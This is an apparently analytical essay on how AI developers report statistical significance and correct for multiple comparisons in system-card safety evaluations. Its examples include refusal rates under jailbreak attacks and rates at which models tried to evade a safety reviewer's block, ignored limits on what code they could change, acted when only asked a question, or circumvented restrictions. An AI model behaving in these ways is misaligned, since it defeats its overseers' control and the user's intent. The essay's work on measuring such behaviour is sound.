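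OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) follows the same pattern. It compares Astra mainly with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's image scores generally improved, but OpenAI wrote that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". An appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, contains several similar remarks.

One comparison in the appendix applies both standards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Luna scored higher than its predecessor in five of six evaluations of how models treat users under 18, without saying whether those gains were statistically significant. It describes the regression in the sixth, on self-harm, as not statistically significant. OpenAI therefore requires significance before counting a small loss, but not before counting a small gain. There are exceptions where it does report that a gain was significant, including the two improvements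 in March and an improvement by both smaller models on erotic images.

A report can reasonably warn readers that a small fall may be due to chance, but the same warning applies to small rises. Shorter tests are more likely to produce results that are not significant. For example, a developer with 40 prompts on extremism could truthfully report that a fall of 7.5 points was not significant.

Multiple-comparison correction would not help here. It makes the cut-off for significance stricter, so it cannot make a non-significant regression significant. Some significant regressions would become non-significant, and a developer could then describe more regressions as possible noise. Correction reduces the risk of falsely reporting a change, but a developer who reports no change needs a test long enough to detect one.

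A developer can also act on a fall in a score without settling whether it is statistically significant. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026. One is that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. If the fall had been a fluke, this response would have caused some needless refusals, but ignoring a real fall could have done more harm.

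### What intervals and counts make possible

Some tables give readers much more information. OpenAI tested the GPT-6 models against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which other AI models had written when OpenAI instructed them to defeat earlier versions of GPT. The table shows how often three of the GPT-6 models refused to give unsafe help, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
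|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% (8.3 to 14.9) | 5.8% (3.6 to 8.1) | 97.3% (95.6 to 98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% (8.8 to 15.5) | 10.3% (7.4 to 13.5) | 98.2% (96.8 to 99.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% (18.1 to 26.5) | 21.6% (17.6 to 25.7) | 94.7% (92.5 to 96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% (33.1 to 43.0) | 48.3% (43.2 to 53.3) | 98.3% (96.9 to 99.5) |
| Cyber | 57.0% (51.9 to 62.1) | 59.0% (53.9 to 64.1) | 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4) |

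OpenAI does not print the number of prompts beside these results, but the widths of the intervals correspond to roughly 400 prompts for each type of request. The ten scores for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same table also fit this number, since each matches a whole number of refusals out of 400.

Astra's smallest gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is 32.5 points, on cyber requests. That is more than ten standard errors, so no plausible correction would change the conclusion that Astra did better on these prompts. However, prompts chosen because older models fail on them tend to overstate a new model's improvement.

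Correction could affect whether the differences between the two older models count as statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate was 5.7 points lower than GPT-5.5's on high-risk biology requests and 10.3 points higher on requests about severe violence. The p-values, calculated from the intervals and assuming the two sets of answers are independent, are about 0.005 and 0.004. Both differences would pass the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.01 for five comparisons. Neither would pass the cut-off of 0.001 for all 50 comparisons in the full table, which has five models and therefore ten pairs. OpenAI reports no tests or corrections with the table, but readers can use the intervals to apply a standard of their choice.

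Raw counts also let readers estimate the uncertainty in a comparison. In another evaluation, OpenAI had its models redo 50,319 coding tasks from its own employees' work, while an automated monitor flagged misaligned behaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66, which OpenAI describes as a 36% reduction. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is 6% to 57%, and the p-value is about 0.02. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but its size is very uncertain, and the result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for as few as three tests.

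The Astra card also gives counts for some other results. OpenAI reports that Dots, a type of agent that runs continuously, passed 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%) in a test of whether they respect changes to their permissions. From the count, a reader can calculate that the true rate is plausibly between about 81% and 97%.

Elsewhere in the same card, a table of misaligned actions in simulated workplaces gives no sample sizes or intervals. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rates, each measured with and without extra instructions about when to ask for confirmation. Astra has the lower rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and the models tie at zero in the other. The overall rate without the extra instructions fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, which is clear evidence of improvement if the test had at least a few hundred tasks. The rate of attempts to circumvent restrictions fell from 0.4% to zero, which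 is hard to interpret without the sample size. The 0.4% could be one task in 250, which would be almost no evidence of improvement, or 20 tasks in 5,000, which would be strong evidence.

### Anthropic's margins of error

Anthropic reports that the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests was 96.34% ± 0.16 points for Opus 5 and 94.67% ± 0.73 points for Fable 5.1. In published research, a ± figure can mean either one standard error or half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which is nearly twice as large. The evidence that the two models differ is weaker if these figures are standard errors.

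If the margins are standard errors, the standard error of the 1.67-point gap is √(0.73² + 0.16²), or 0.75 points, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.025. If they are 95% margins, the gap is about 4.4 standard errors, with a p-value close to 0.00001. Both p-values are below 0.05. But Anthropic's overall rates for harmful and benign requests allow eight comparisons between the new model and four older ones, and a Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons lowers the cut-off to 0.006. The gap would meet that cut-off only if the margins are 95% margins. Both calculations ignore pairing, and a paired analysis would probably give a smaller standard error if the models answered the same prompts.

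The margins also differ by more than the difference in scores can explain. Under the usual formula for independent responses, Opus 5's margin implies more than 14 times as many responses as Fable 5.1's. The totals would be about 13,800 for Opus 5 and 950 for Fable 5.1 if the ± is a standard error, or about 52,900 and 3,600 if it is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. Anthropic may have tested Opus 5, the older model, far more, or it may have calculated the two margins differently. It could remove the ambiguity by defining the ± and listing the sample sizes.

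### Tests that change from card to card

OpenAI advises against combining several system cards to fill the gaps in one, because its policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time. These changes can shift results by more than the differences between models.

OpenAI uses HealthBench to measure the quality and safety of answers about health, and its scores show how updating a test can change a comparison between models. In March, OpenAI reported scores of 63.3% for GPT-5.2 and 62.6% for GPT-5.4, a gap of less than one point. By April, it had updated its implementation of the test and recalculated the scores. Before adjustment for answer length, they were 60.7% and 55.7%, a gap of five points. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4% on the April version, also before adjustment. Comparing that with GPT-5.4's March score would make the newer model look about four points worse, although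 it scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the April version.

Scores can also change within a single card. One of OpenAI's alignment tests measures how often a model tries to get around a safety reviewer that has just blocked its action. In the main text of the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. Less than three weeks after publication, OpenAI added results from slightly updated versions of its alignment tests, in which the same model's rate was 7.3%. On the same day, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because the original run was misconfigured.

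The selection of tests also changes between reports. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on MentalHealthBench and "Blocker Deception" that the September appendix on models of the same names did not have. New tests are often better, but frequent changes make it hard to follow a trend across several cards.

Confidence intervals and p-values usually account only for random variation from sampling prompts and responses, not for changes to the grader or the test itself. So the most reliable comparison is usually between models that the developer ran at the same time, with the same prompts and grader.

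### Searches through many categories

A missing correction matters most when someone searches many results and reports the ones that stand out. OpenAI did this when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 as coding agents. It gave both models the same partly finished tasks from internal use, and an automated monitor checked what they did next for misaligned behaviour. Overall, GPT-5.5 seemed slightly more misaligned, though nearly all the problems were minor. OpenAI then sorted the flagged cases into subcategories by what the user wanted and what the model did wrong.

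The subcategories with statistically significant increases included GPT-5.5 acting as though existing work was its own, ignoring limits on what code it could change, and taking action when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI does not say alongside these findings how many subcategories it tested or whether it corrected for the number. If there were 60 and the models were equal, the usual cut-off would produce about three false positives, half of them increases. OpenAI also formed the subcategories from the flagged cases themselves, which can make chance clusters look meaningful.

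The findings are still useful for deciding where to look. People reviewed the subcategories, and an engineer can read the cases and judge whether the behaviour is a problem. But the p-values alone are weak evidence that any particular behaviour became more common. A fresh set of tasks would test this better.

The two improvements that OpenAI announced in March came from a shorter list of nine tests. If the tests were independent and the two models were equal, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one spurious gain at the 0.05 cut-off, but only a 2% chance of two or more. It is therefore unlikely that both gains were flukes, although one of them could have been. If the p-values had been reported, readers could have checked each one against the corrected cut-off of 0.0056.

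Anthropic also searched 16 policy areas when it traced most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to one of them, illegal substances. Some area will always have the largest fall, even when all the differences are noise, but the size of this fall makes chance a less likely explanation. If the areas have equal numbers of prompts, one that accounts for more than half of an overall gap of 1.67 points must have fallen by more than 13 points. A fall that large deserves investigation even if the number of prompts is modest.

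### Practice in research papers

Research papers on AI models have no common standard either, but their approaches are often more explicit. In one 2026 paper, the researchers planned 18 comparisons and applied a Bonferroni correction to all of them, which set the cut-off at about 0.0028. Sixteen of the 18 remained significant, since most of the differences were large relative to the noise. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six small models, three of the five significant differences remained so after correction.

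Other researchers corrected the p-values from paired tests. Some controlled the false discovery rate (the expected share of significant results that are false positives), but only for secondary outcomes. This separates a few main questions from a longer list of other measurements, where chance findings are more likely to accumulate. The approach works only if researchers choose the main questions before seeing the results, because otherwise they could promote whichever outcome turned out best. None of the OpenAI tables described above marks any comparison as the main one.

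At least one paper from 2026 left its p-values uncorrected and explained why. This can be a sound choice if the paper also reports every test and its p-value, because readers who disagree can then apply a correction themselves. They cannot do so if the paper states only that most regressions were not significant.

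## Correction procedures and the choice of which tests to count together

A developer correcting for multiple comparisons has to choose a procedure and decide which tests it covers. Either choice can change which results count as significant, so a report needs to state both.

### Three procedures on the same ten p-values

Suppose a developer compares two models in ten policy areas and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Seven are below 0.05. The table shows the cut-off for each p-value under three common procedures.

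| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
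| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | 7 (uncorrected) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Bonferroni correction gives every test the same cut-off, 0.05 / 10, and two results pass. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives a short proof that this controls the family-wise error rate. Suppose the two models are equal in M₀ of the M areas. Each of those areas has at most a 0.05 / M chance of producing a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of these separate chances, which is at most M₀ × 0.05 / M and therefore at most 0.05. This limit holds however the tests are related, because when false positives tend to occur together, the sum counts the overlap more than once and the true probability is lower.

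The proof requires accurate p-values, including very small ones, for which common approximations are least reliable. *Mind the Cap* (2026), a study of how well models reason in different languages, checked its p-values by simulation. Its tests produced slightly too many false positives at the strictest cut-off its correction used, so the researchers multiplied every p-value by 1.3 before correcting.

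In Holm's procedure, from 1979, the analyst first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 10. If it passes, the analyst compares the next smallest with 0.05 / 9, then the next with 0.05 / 8, and so on. The analyst stops at the first failure and treats all the remaining results as non-significant. In the example, the third p-value fails, so the same two differences are significant under Holm as under Bonferroni. A third p-value of 0.006 would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni.

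Holm's procedure controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's under the same conditions, despite its looser cut-offs, and it never finds fewer differences. When the analyst first wrongly declares a difference, all earlier declarations were correct, so all M₀ areas with no true difference are still untested and the cut-off is at most 0.05 / M₀. A mistake is therefore possible only if at least one of those M₀ p-values is that small, and by Bonferroni's argument the probability of that is at most 5%.

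Benjamini and Hochberg proposed their procedure in 1995 to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The cut-off for each p-value is its rank, counting from the smallest, divided by the number of tests and multiplied by 0.05. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its cut-off, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Here the sixth p-value, 0.028, is below its cut-off of 0.030, and the seventh is above its cut-off, so six results are significant. If the fifth p-value had been 0.026, it would have been above its cut-off of 0.025 but still significant, because the sixth met its cut-off.

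The procedure accepts as many results as it can while keeping the estimated share of false positives among them at or below 5%. If the models were equal in all ten areas, a cut-off of 0.028 would produce 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 false positives on average. Six results pass at that cut-off, so the estimated share is 0.28 / 6, or 4.7%. Raising the cut-off to 0.04 would add a seventh result but increase the estimate to 0.40 / 7, or 5.7%.

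The 5% is an average over many uses of the procedure, so any one report may contain a larger share of false positives. If the models do not differ on any test, every significant result is a false positive, and the procedure limits the chance of getting even one to 5%, as Bonferroni does. It becomes more lenient only when there is evidence of real differences.

The usual proof covers independent tests and some kinds of positively related ones. A version of the procedure by Benjamini and Yekutieli works however the tests are related, but it divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. Only the smallest of the ten p-values would then pass, compared with two under Bonferroni.

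The choice between the two error rates depends on how the results will be used. An engineer looking for policy areas to investigate can tolerate one false lead in 20, so Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice. A public claim that a model has become safer on one subject needs Holm's stronger guarantee. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) bases its conclusions on Holm and uses Benjamini-Hochberg to check whether they depend on the stricter correction. It draws conclusions only from tests that had at least 80% power at the Holm cut-off.

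The choice of correction procedure can change which differences count as significant. *evalci* applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairwise differences between nine language models' published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. Their uncorrected p-values were roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The other 33 differences were significant, so the smallest of these three p-values had to meet a cut-off of 0.05 / 3, or 0.017, and it was slightly too high. Benjamini-Hochberg would have declared all 36 differences significant, because even the largest p-value was below 0.05.

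### Tests that overlap

Safety tests also overlap for reasons other than translated prompts. Several benchmarks may rely on the same grader, and comparisons of a new model with four older ones all use the same answers from the new model. Chance errors in these tests tend to coincide, as they do in tests of neighbouring DNA variants.

Bonferroni correction is still valid here, but it is stricter than necessary. If all seven languages in the 112-cell example gave identical results, there would be only 16 distinct tests. A cut-off of 0.05 / 16, or 0.0031, would then be enough, which is seven times the 0.00045 that Bonferroni requires for 112 tests.

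The effective number of tests expresses this overlap as a single figure. It is the number of independent tests that would need the same cut-off:

effective number of tests = ln(1 − 0.05) / ln(1 − c)

Here, c is the per-test cut-off that gives a family-wise error rate of exactly 5%, and ln is the natural logarithm. Halle, Bakke and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies*, estimated c for 9,802 variants on chromosome 21, using data from 1,148 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and 420 controls. Their estimate was 7.44 × 10⁻⁶, which is less strict than the Bonferroni cut-off of 5.10 × 10⁻⁶. By the formula, the 9,802 tests were equivalent to about 6,900 independent ones.

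They obtained the looser cut-off with a permutation method, much like the sham studies that Dudbridge and Gusnanto used for the whole genome. They shuffled the "patient" and "control" labels 500,000 times, which removed any real association but left the relationships between variants intact.

The cut-off was 46% looser, but this reduces the effect size needed for significance by less than 2%, because when p-values are this small, a slight change in effect size changes them a lot. The method was also slow, taking 85 hours for chromosome 22. Quicker methods estimate the effective number of tests directly from the correlations between variants, but Halle and colleagues object that many of these have not been proven to control the family-wise error rate.

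Permutation can help more when tests overlap heavily, and it is easy to apply to paired data. Suppose a developer translates one set of harmful prompts into seven languages and compares a new model with an older one. In every language, the models behave differently on the same eight prompts, and the new model does better on all eight. If the models were equally good, each of those prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the two-sided p-value in each language is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.0078. This narrowly misses the Bonferroni cut-off for seven tests, 0.0071, in all seven languages.

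For the permutation test, the analyst randomly swaps the two models' names on each prompt, making the same swap in all seven languages. Eight prompts give 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of swaps. Only two patterns, swapping every prompt or none, produce a result as one-sided as the real one in any language. The corrected p-value is therefore 2 / 256, or 0.0078, and the difference is significant. If each language had used its own eight prompts, the analyst would have had to swap names separately in each language, and the corrected p-value would have been 0.053. The test accounts for the amount of overlap without anyone having to estimate it. It assumes that the names would be interchangeable on every prompt if the models were equal.

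Overlap within a single cell causes a different problem, which correction cannot solve. If many of a cell's 300 prompts are variations on the same few scenarios, they contain less information than 300 unrelated prompts, and the usual standard error is too small. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes with 250 groups of related questions, the correct standard error of a model's score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the usual one, depending on group size and how closely related the questions in each group were.

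If comparisons between two models were affected even to the lower degree, Bonferroni correction across 112 cells would leave about 1.4 false positives on average when the models were equal, instead of 0.05. Developers therefore need to group related prompts when calculating standard errors, before they correct for multiple comparisons.

Moderate overlap between tests is less of a problem for Benjamini-Hochberg than the limits of its proof might suggest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Graphical-model Based Multiple Testing under Dependence*, simulated families of 3,000 to 10,000 related tests with a target false discovery rate of 10%. Benjamini-Hochberg kept the rate below the target. A method that used the relationships between tests found more of the true effects, but it exceeded the target in the most densely connected family when those effects were weak.

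### Comparing several models at once

A developer who compares several models can correct for testing every pair. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equal models, this correction cut the family-wise error rate from 19.2% to 4.2%. The developer can instead begin with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a single test of whether the models differ at all. It compares the spread between the models' average scores with the variation that remains after accounting for how hard each question is. In the same simulation, this test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. A significant result does not show which models differ, so Mandujano Reyes recommends following it with corrected tests of the pairs.

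Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on MMLU-Pro, where they scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. The overall test gave a p-value of 0.0005. Ignoring which question each answer belonged to would have raised the p-value to 0.013, because differences in question difficulty would have counted as noise.

Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and Holm's procedure and Bonferroni kept the same three. Correction raised the gap needed for significance from about 2.5 percentage points to about 3.8, and the two pairs that dropped out had gaps of 3.3 and 3.6 points. One of the remaining three narrowly missed the cut-off of 0.0033, with a p-value of 0.0034, when Mandujano Reyes analysed the same scores with a different but equally reasonable statistical model.

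Benjamini-Hochberg would probably have kept all five differences, because the largest of their p-values was about 0.01 and the cut-off for the fifth-smallest of 15 p-values is 0.017. The choice of procedure doesn't change the evidence for the two disputed differences, only whether that evidence is considered strong enough to report them.

### The dispute over correcting at all

Some researchers reject correction altogether. The epidemiologist Rothman made the best-known case in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that routine correction treats chance as the default explanation for everything researchers observe, while scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. In his view, correction protects against false positives only where no association exists, and it causes researchers to miss real associations. He thought scientists should be willing to follow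 leads that may turn out to be wrong.

Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objected that correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. Perneger recommended that researchers simply describe which tests they did and why. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, also questioned the need for correction, and thought researchers should seldom use significance tests. On this view, a developer who publishes all 112 differences with their standard errors has nothing to correct, and the need for correction arises when the developer picks out a few as significant.

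Pawitan and Sjölander use a cancer trial to show that Perneger's complaint has some force. Researchers compared a drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for a measure of how well patients could function day to day. Bonferroni correction multiplies this by ten, giving 0.07, so the drug had no significant effects after correction. But suppose the researchers gave the data on that measure to a second team that had always planned to study only that measure. The second team could reasonably call the same result significant.

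The right cut-off for significance can depend on a researcher's intentions, even when only one test is run. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a scientist who collects 100 observations and finds a difference of 2.1 standard errors, which is significant at the usual cut-off of 1.96. If the scientist would have collected another 100 after a disappointing result, there were two chances to succeed, and the cut-off should have been 2.18. The same applies to a developer who would have rerun an evaluation after a poor score, even if a good first score made the rerun unnecessary.

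*Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) replies to both Rothman and Perneger. Correction does not assume that chance explains everything. If the models are equal on even two of a report's tests, the probability of a false positive without correction is about twice the intended 5%. A Bonferroni-corrected test also supports a conclusion about its own cell, not just the conclusion that something somewhere has changed.

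Frane is equally critical of researchers who refuse to correct because they would lose power. That reasoning could justify any cut-off, since a looser one always gives more power. Frane found nine papers that made this defence in the same sentence, word for word, citing Rothman. A larger sample is a better remedy, although it can be expensive. If a larger sample is impossible, researchers can report a trend and wait for a second study before making a claim.

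Frane's argument is stronger when a developer is announcing results than when an investigator is searching for them. Rothman was right that an investigator should follow up suggestive results, and a non-significant result after correction is no reason to stop looking. But readers of a system card usually cannot rerun the tests, so they have to rely on the developer's choice of what to report.

#### Models that are never exactly equal

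Rothman's point is stronger for AI, because two models with different training will almost never have exactly the same true failure rate on any test. One might fail on 4.00% of all possible prompts and the other on 4.01%. The null hypothesis that their rates are equal is then false, so strictly speaking there can be no false positives to guard against. Exceptions, such as one model released under two names, are rare.

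Chance can still mislead the reader about which model is better. If the true differences in all 112 cells are tiny, uncorrected tests will produce about 5.6 significant results on average, and nearly half will point in the wrong direction. In those two or three cells, the new model would appear significantly safer when it is very slightly worse, or the reverse. Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any such mistake in the whole grid to 2.5%.

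Frane adds that researchers who care more about the size of a difference than about its p-value can correct their confidence intervals instead. In the typical cell of the 112-cell example, the ordinary 95% interval ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.5. To have 95% confidence that all 112 intervals contain the true differences, the developer would have to widen this one to between a loss of about 3.5 points and a gain of about 5.5. These intervals are valid whether or not any of the models are equal. Hierarchical models, which estimate all the cells together, also avoid the question of whether any models are exactly equal.

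### How the family changes the verdict

Suppose a test shows that the new model gives more harmful answers to Hindi prompts about illegal substances, with a p-value of 0.002. Whether this result is significant after Bonferroni correction depends on which other tests are counted in the same family.

| Family | Number of tests | Cut-off | Is 0.002 significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This cell alone, chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
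| Illegal substances in seven languages | 7 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| All 16 policy areas in Hindi | 16 | 0.0031 | Yes |
| All harmful requests | 112 | 0.00045 | No |
| Harmful and benign requests | 224 | 0.00022 | No |
| All requests, compared with four older models | 896 | 0.000056 | No |

This lets developers choose a convenient answer. Pawitan and Sjölander point out that if the family is all the tests in one paper, researchers can avoid correction by splitting their results across several papers. A developer could do the same by moving results to an appendix or a later update. A developer who would prefer a regression not to be significant could instead choose a very large family.

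With Benjamini-Hochberg, whether a test passes depends on the other p-values in its family as well as the number of tests. The table below shows how many of the ten p-values from the start of the section pass when the developer adds ten other tests to the family.

| Tests in the family | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Plus ten with p-values below 0.0001 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
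| Plus ten with p-values above 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Adding ten obvious differences makes the original results more likely to be declared significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because a longer list of discoveries can contain more false ones without exceeding 5%. This can be seriously misleading. Suppose a developer puts 100 capability tests, on which the new model is plainly better, in the same family as 100 safety tests on which nothing has changed. About 103 differences would be declared significant. Two or three of them would be false, which is well within the limit, but these would be the only safety findings in the report. Testing the safety results as a separate family would leave only a 5% chance of reporting any false safety finding.

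Frane accepts that choosing a family is partly subjective, but so is choosing a sample size or deciding how large an effect has to be to matter. Correcting for every test in a researcher's career would be absurd, and treating every test in isolation is also extreme. A practical rule is to group the tests that could each support the same claim. If a developer will announce that a model has become safer in Hindi whenever any of the 16 Hindi results is significant, those 16 tests form a family. If a summary may quote the most striking result from anywhere in the card, the family should include every test in the card.

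Similarly, geneticists usually apply the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold to each trait separately, however many traits they study. Pawitan and Sjölander regard this as inconsistent, but it fits how people use the results, because someone studying diabetes has little interest in how many variants the same researchers tested for height.

Recent AI papers group their tests for correction in several ways. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) shows only seven comparisons with its base model for each benchmark, but corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems. This keeps the family of tests the same whichever systems perform best. The researchers acknowledge that this is more conservative than correcting only for a few comparisons planned in advance.

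*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies the Holm correction within each group of related tests, rather than across the whole paper. The researchers argue that the groups address logically separate questions and that correcting across all of them would make their main test too likely to miss a real effect. They list every headline p-value with its group, sample size and effect size, so that readers who disagree can apply a wider correction.

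In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a change to a translation system with three models on ten benchmarks. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction, they found 18 significant gains, two significant losses and no significant difference in the other ten tests. If all 30 tests formed one family, readers can expect about one of the 20 significant results to be false, but cannot tell which.

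### How clinical trials settle the question in advance

Medical regulators face a similar difficulty, because a drug trial may measure dozens of outcomes and its sponsor has a financial interest in finding a benefit. They make the sponsor rank the outcomes and choose the tests before seeing the results.

FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US medicines regulator, divides outcomes into three groups. Primary outcomes determine whether the trial succeeded. Secondary outcomes can support further claims only after the trial has succeeded on the primary ones. Everything else is exploratory and needs no correction, because the sponsor does not draw conclusions from it. TGA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), the Australian regulator's copy of European guidance from 2002, likewise accepts that a trial may need no correction if the sponsor named its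 primary outcome and declared the others only supportive.

When a trial has several primary outcomes, whether the sponsor must correct for multiple tests depends on how many outcomes must succeed. The FDA gives the example of a burn treatment that might speed healing or reduce scarring. Either benefit would be enough, so the treatment has two chances to succeed and the sponsor must correct for testing both. A migraine drug, by contrast, may have to relieve both pain and the patient's most troublesome other symptom. A fluke on one outcome would not be enough for approval, so the sponsor can test each at the full 0.05 significance level.

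Requiring success on every outcome reduces overall power. If two independent tests each have 80% power, the chance of passing both is 64%. A developer claiming that a model was safer in each of 16 policy areas would not need to correct for multiple comparisons, but if the 16 tests were independent and each had 80% power, the chance of passing them all would be less than 3%.

Sponsors can also avoid correction by testing outcomes in a fixed order, each at 0.05, and stopping at the first failure. The order matters because no later outcome can count as significant after a failure. In FDA's example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second does not count as significant, although it would easily have passed a Bonferroni correction for two tests. Claiming it anyway would bring back the higher risk of false positives that the fixed order was meant to prevent.

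Gatekeeping, a more elaborate plan, applies the same idea to groups of tests. A developer could make the overall rate of harmful answers the primary outcome in its system card. If that rate fell significantly, the developer would test the 16 policy areas with Holm's procedure and publish the 112 individual cells as exploratory results. The cut-off for the primary outcome would then be 0.05 instead of 0.00045. A developer can also divide the 5% unequally, for example by giving 0.04 to the most important test and sharing the remaining 0.01 among the others.

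Some AI researchers already plan their tests this way. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which tests a model that describes data recorded over time, names ten comparisons with rival models as its primary family and applies the Holm correction to them. It reports other comparisons as secondary, with uncorrected confidence intervals. *Mind the Cap* limits its main claims for one family of models to six tests. One of them checks whether any language falls behind by more than five points, so that a trivial gap isn't treated as important.

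AI developers often run the same benchmarks repeatedly during training, so they may already know which results look good by the time they write an analysis plan. They could avoid this by naming the next model's primary outcomes in the current system card, or by reserving a set of prompts that nobody uses until the final test.

A good primary result can also hide a serious decline in one of its components. Heart-drug trials often combine heart attacks, strokes and deaths into one outcome, and the FDA warns that this total can improve while the most serious component gets worse. It expects sponsors to examine the components every time. In a system card, a combined score could similarly improve because harmful answers about minor fraud fell, even though harmful answers about weapons rose.

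The FDA guidance mainly aims to prevent false claims of benefit, and it does not cover unplanned safety analyses. Its rules therefore suit a developer's claims of improvement better than the search for new dangers. A missed regression could harm users, while a false alarm may take an engineer a few days to investigate. A developer can reasonably apply a strict correction before announcing a gain and still investigate a loss that would not be significant after the same correction. If harmful answers about weapons rose sharply, the developer would need to investigate even if the overall test was not significant and the plan allowed no further claims.

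## How much real improvement goes undetected

A developer can estimate the smallest change an evaluation is likely to detect before running it. The calculation requires the number of prompts, the significance threshold, and an estimate of how often the two models will give different results, which the developer can usually get from earlier evaluations. In the 112-cell example, the developer would miss nearly all of the real gains, mostly because each cell has so few prompts.

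### The minimum detectable effect

Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a paired comparison is likely to detect. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

δ = (a + b) × √((ω² + σ₁² / K₁ + σ₂² / K₂) / n)

Here, δ is the minimum detectable effect, and a is the number of standard errors an observed difference must reach to be significant, which is 1.96 at the 0.05 cut-off. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of the observed differences would fall short of that by chance. The true difference therefore has to be larger by a margin, b, which is 0.84 standard errors for 80% power, so a and b add up to 2.80.

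The square root is the standard error of the paired difference, and n is the number of prompts. ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt. For example, the new model might be safer on direct requests but no safer on requests framed as fiction. σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each model's results vary when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers the developer collects from each model per prompt.

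The formula becomes much simpler when each model answers every prompt once and either passes or fails. The three variances then add up to roughly d, the share of prompts on which the models disagree. (The exact figure is d minus the square of the true difference, which is usually tiny.) At the 0.05 cut-off with 80% power:

δ ≈ 2.80 × √(d / n)

*PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) uses this version for a test of whether software can send customer messages in 12 languages to the right department. Its cut-off of 0.01 raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 3.42.

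Readers of a system card rarely know how often two models disagreed, but they can estimate the standard error without that figure. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's score. For a 5% failure rate and 300 prompts, this gives a standard error of 1.26 points, close to the 1.29 points in the 112-cell example. All of Wang's data came from tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the rule may be less accurate for safety tests.

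### What the 112 cells would reveal

In each cell, the models disagree on 5% of 300 prompts, so the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × √(0.05 / 300), or about 3.6 percentage points. The true gain is only one point, or 0.78 standard errors. The measured gain reaches the cut-off of 1.96 standard errors only if chance adds at least 1.18 in the new model's favour, which happens about 12% of the time. The developer would detect about 13 of the 112 real gains and miss the other 99.

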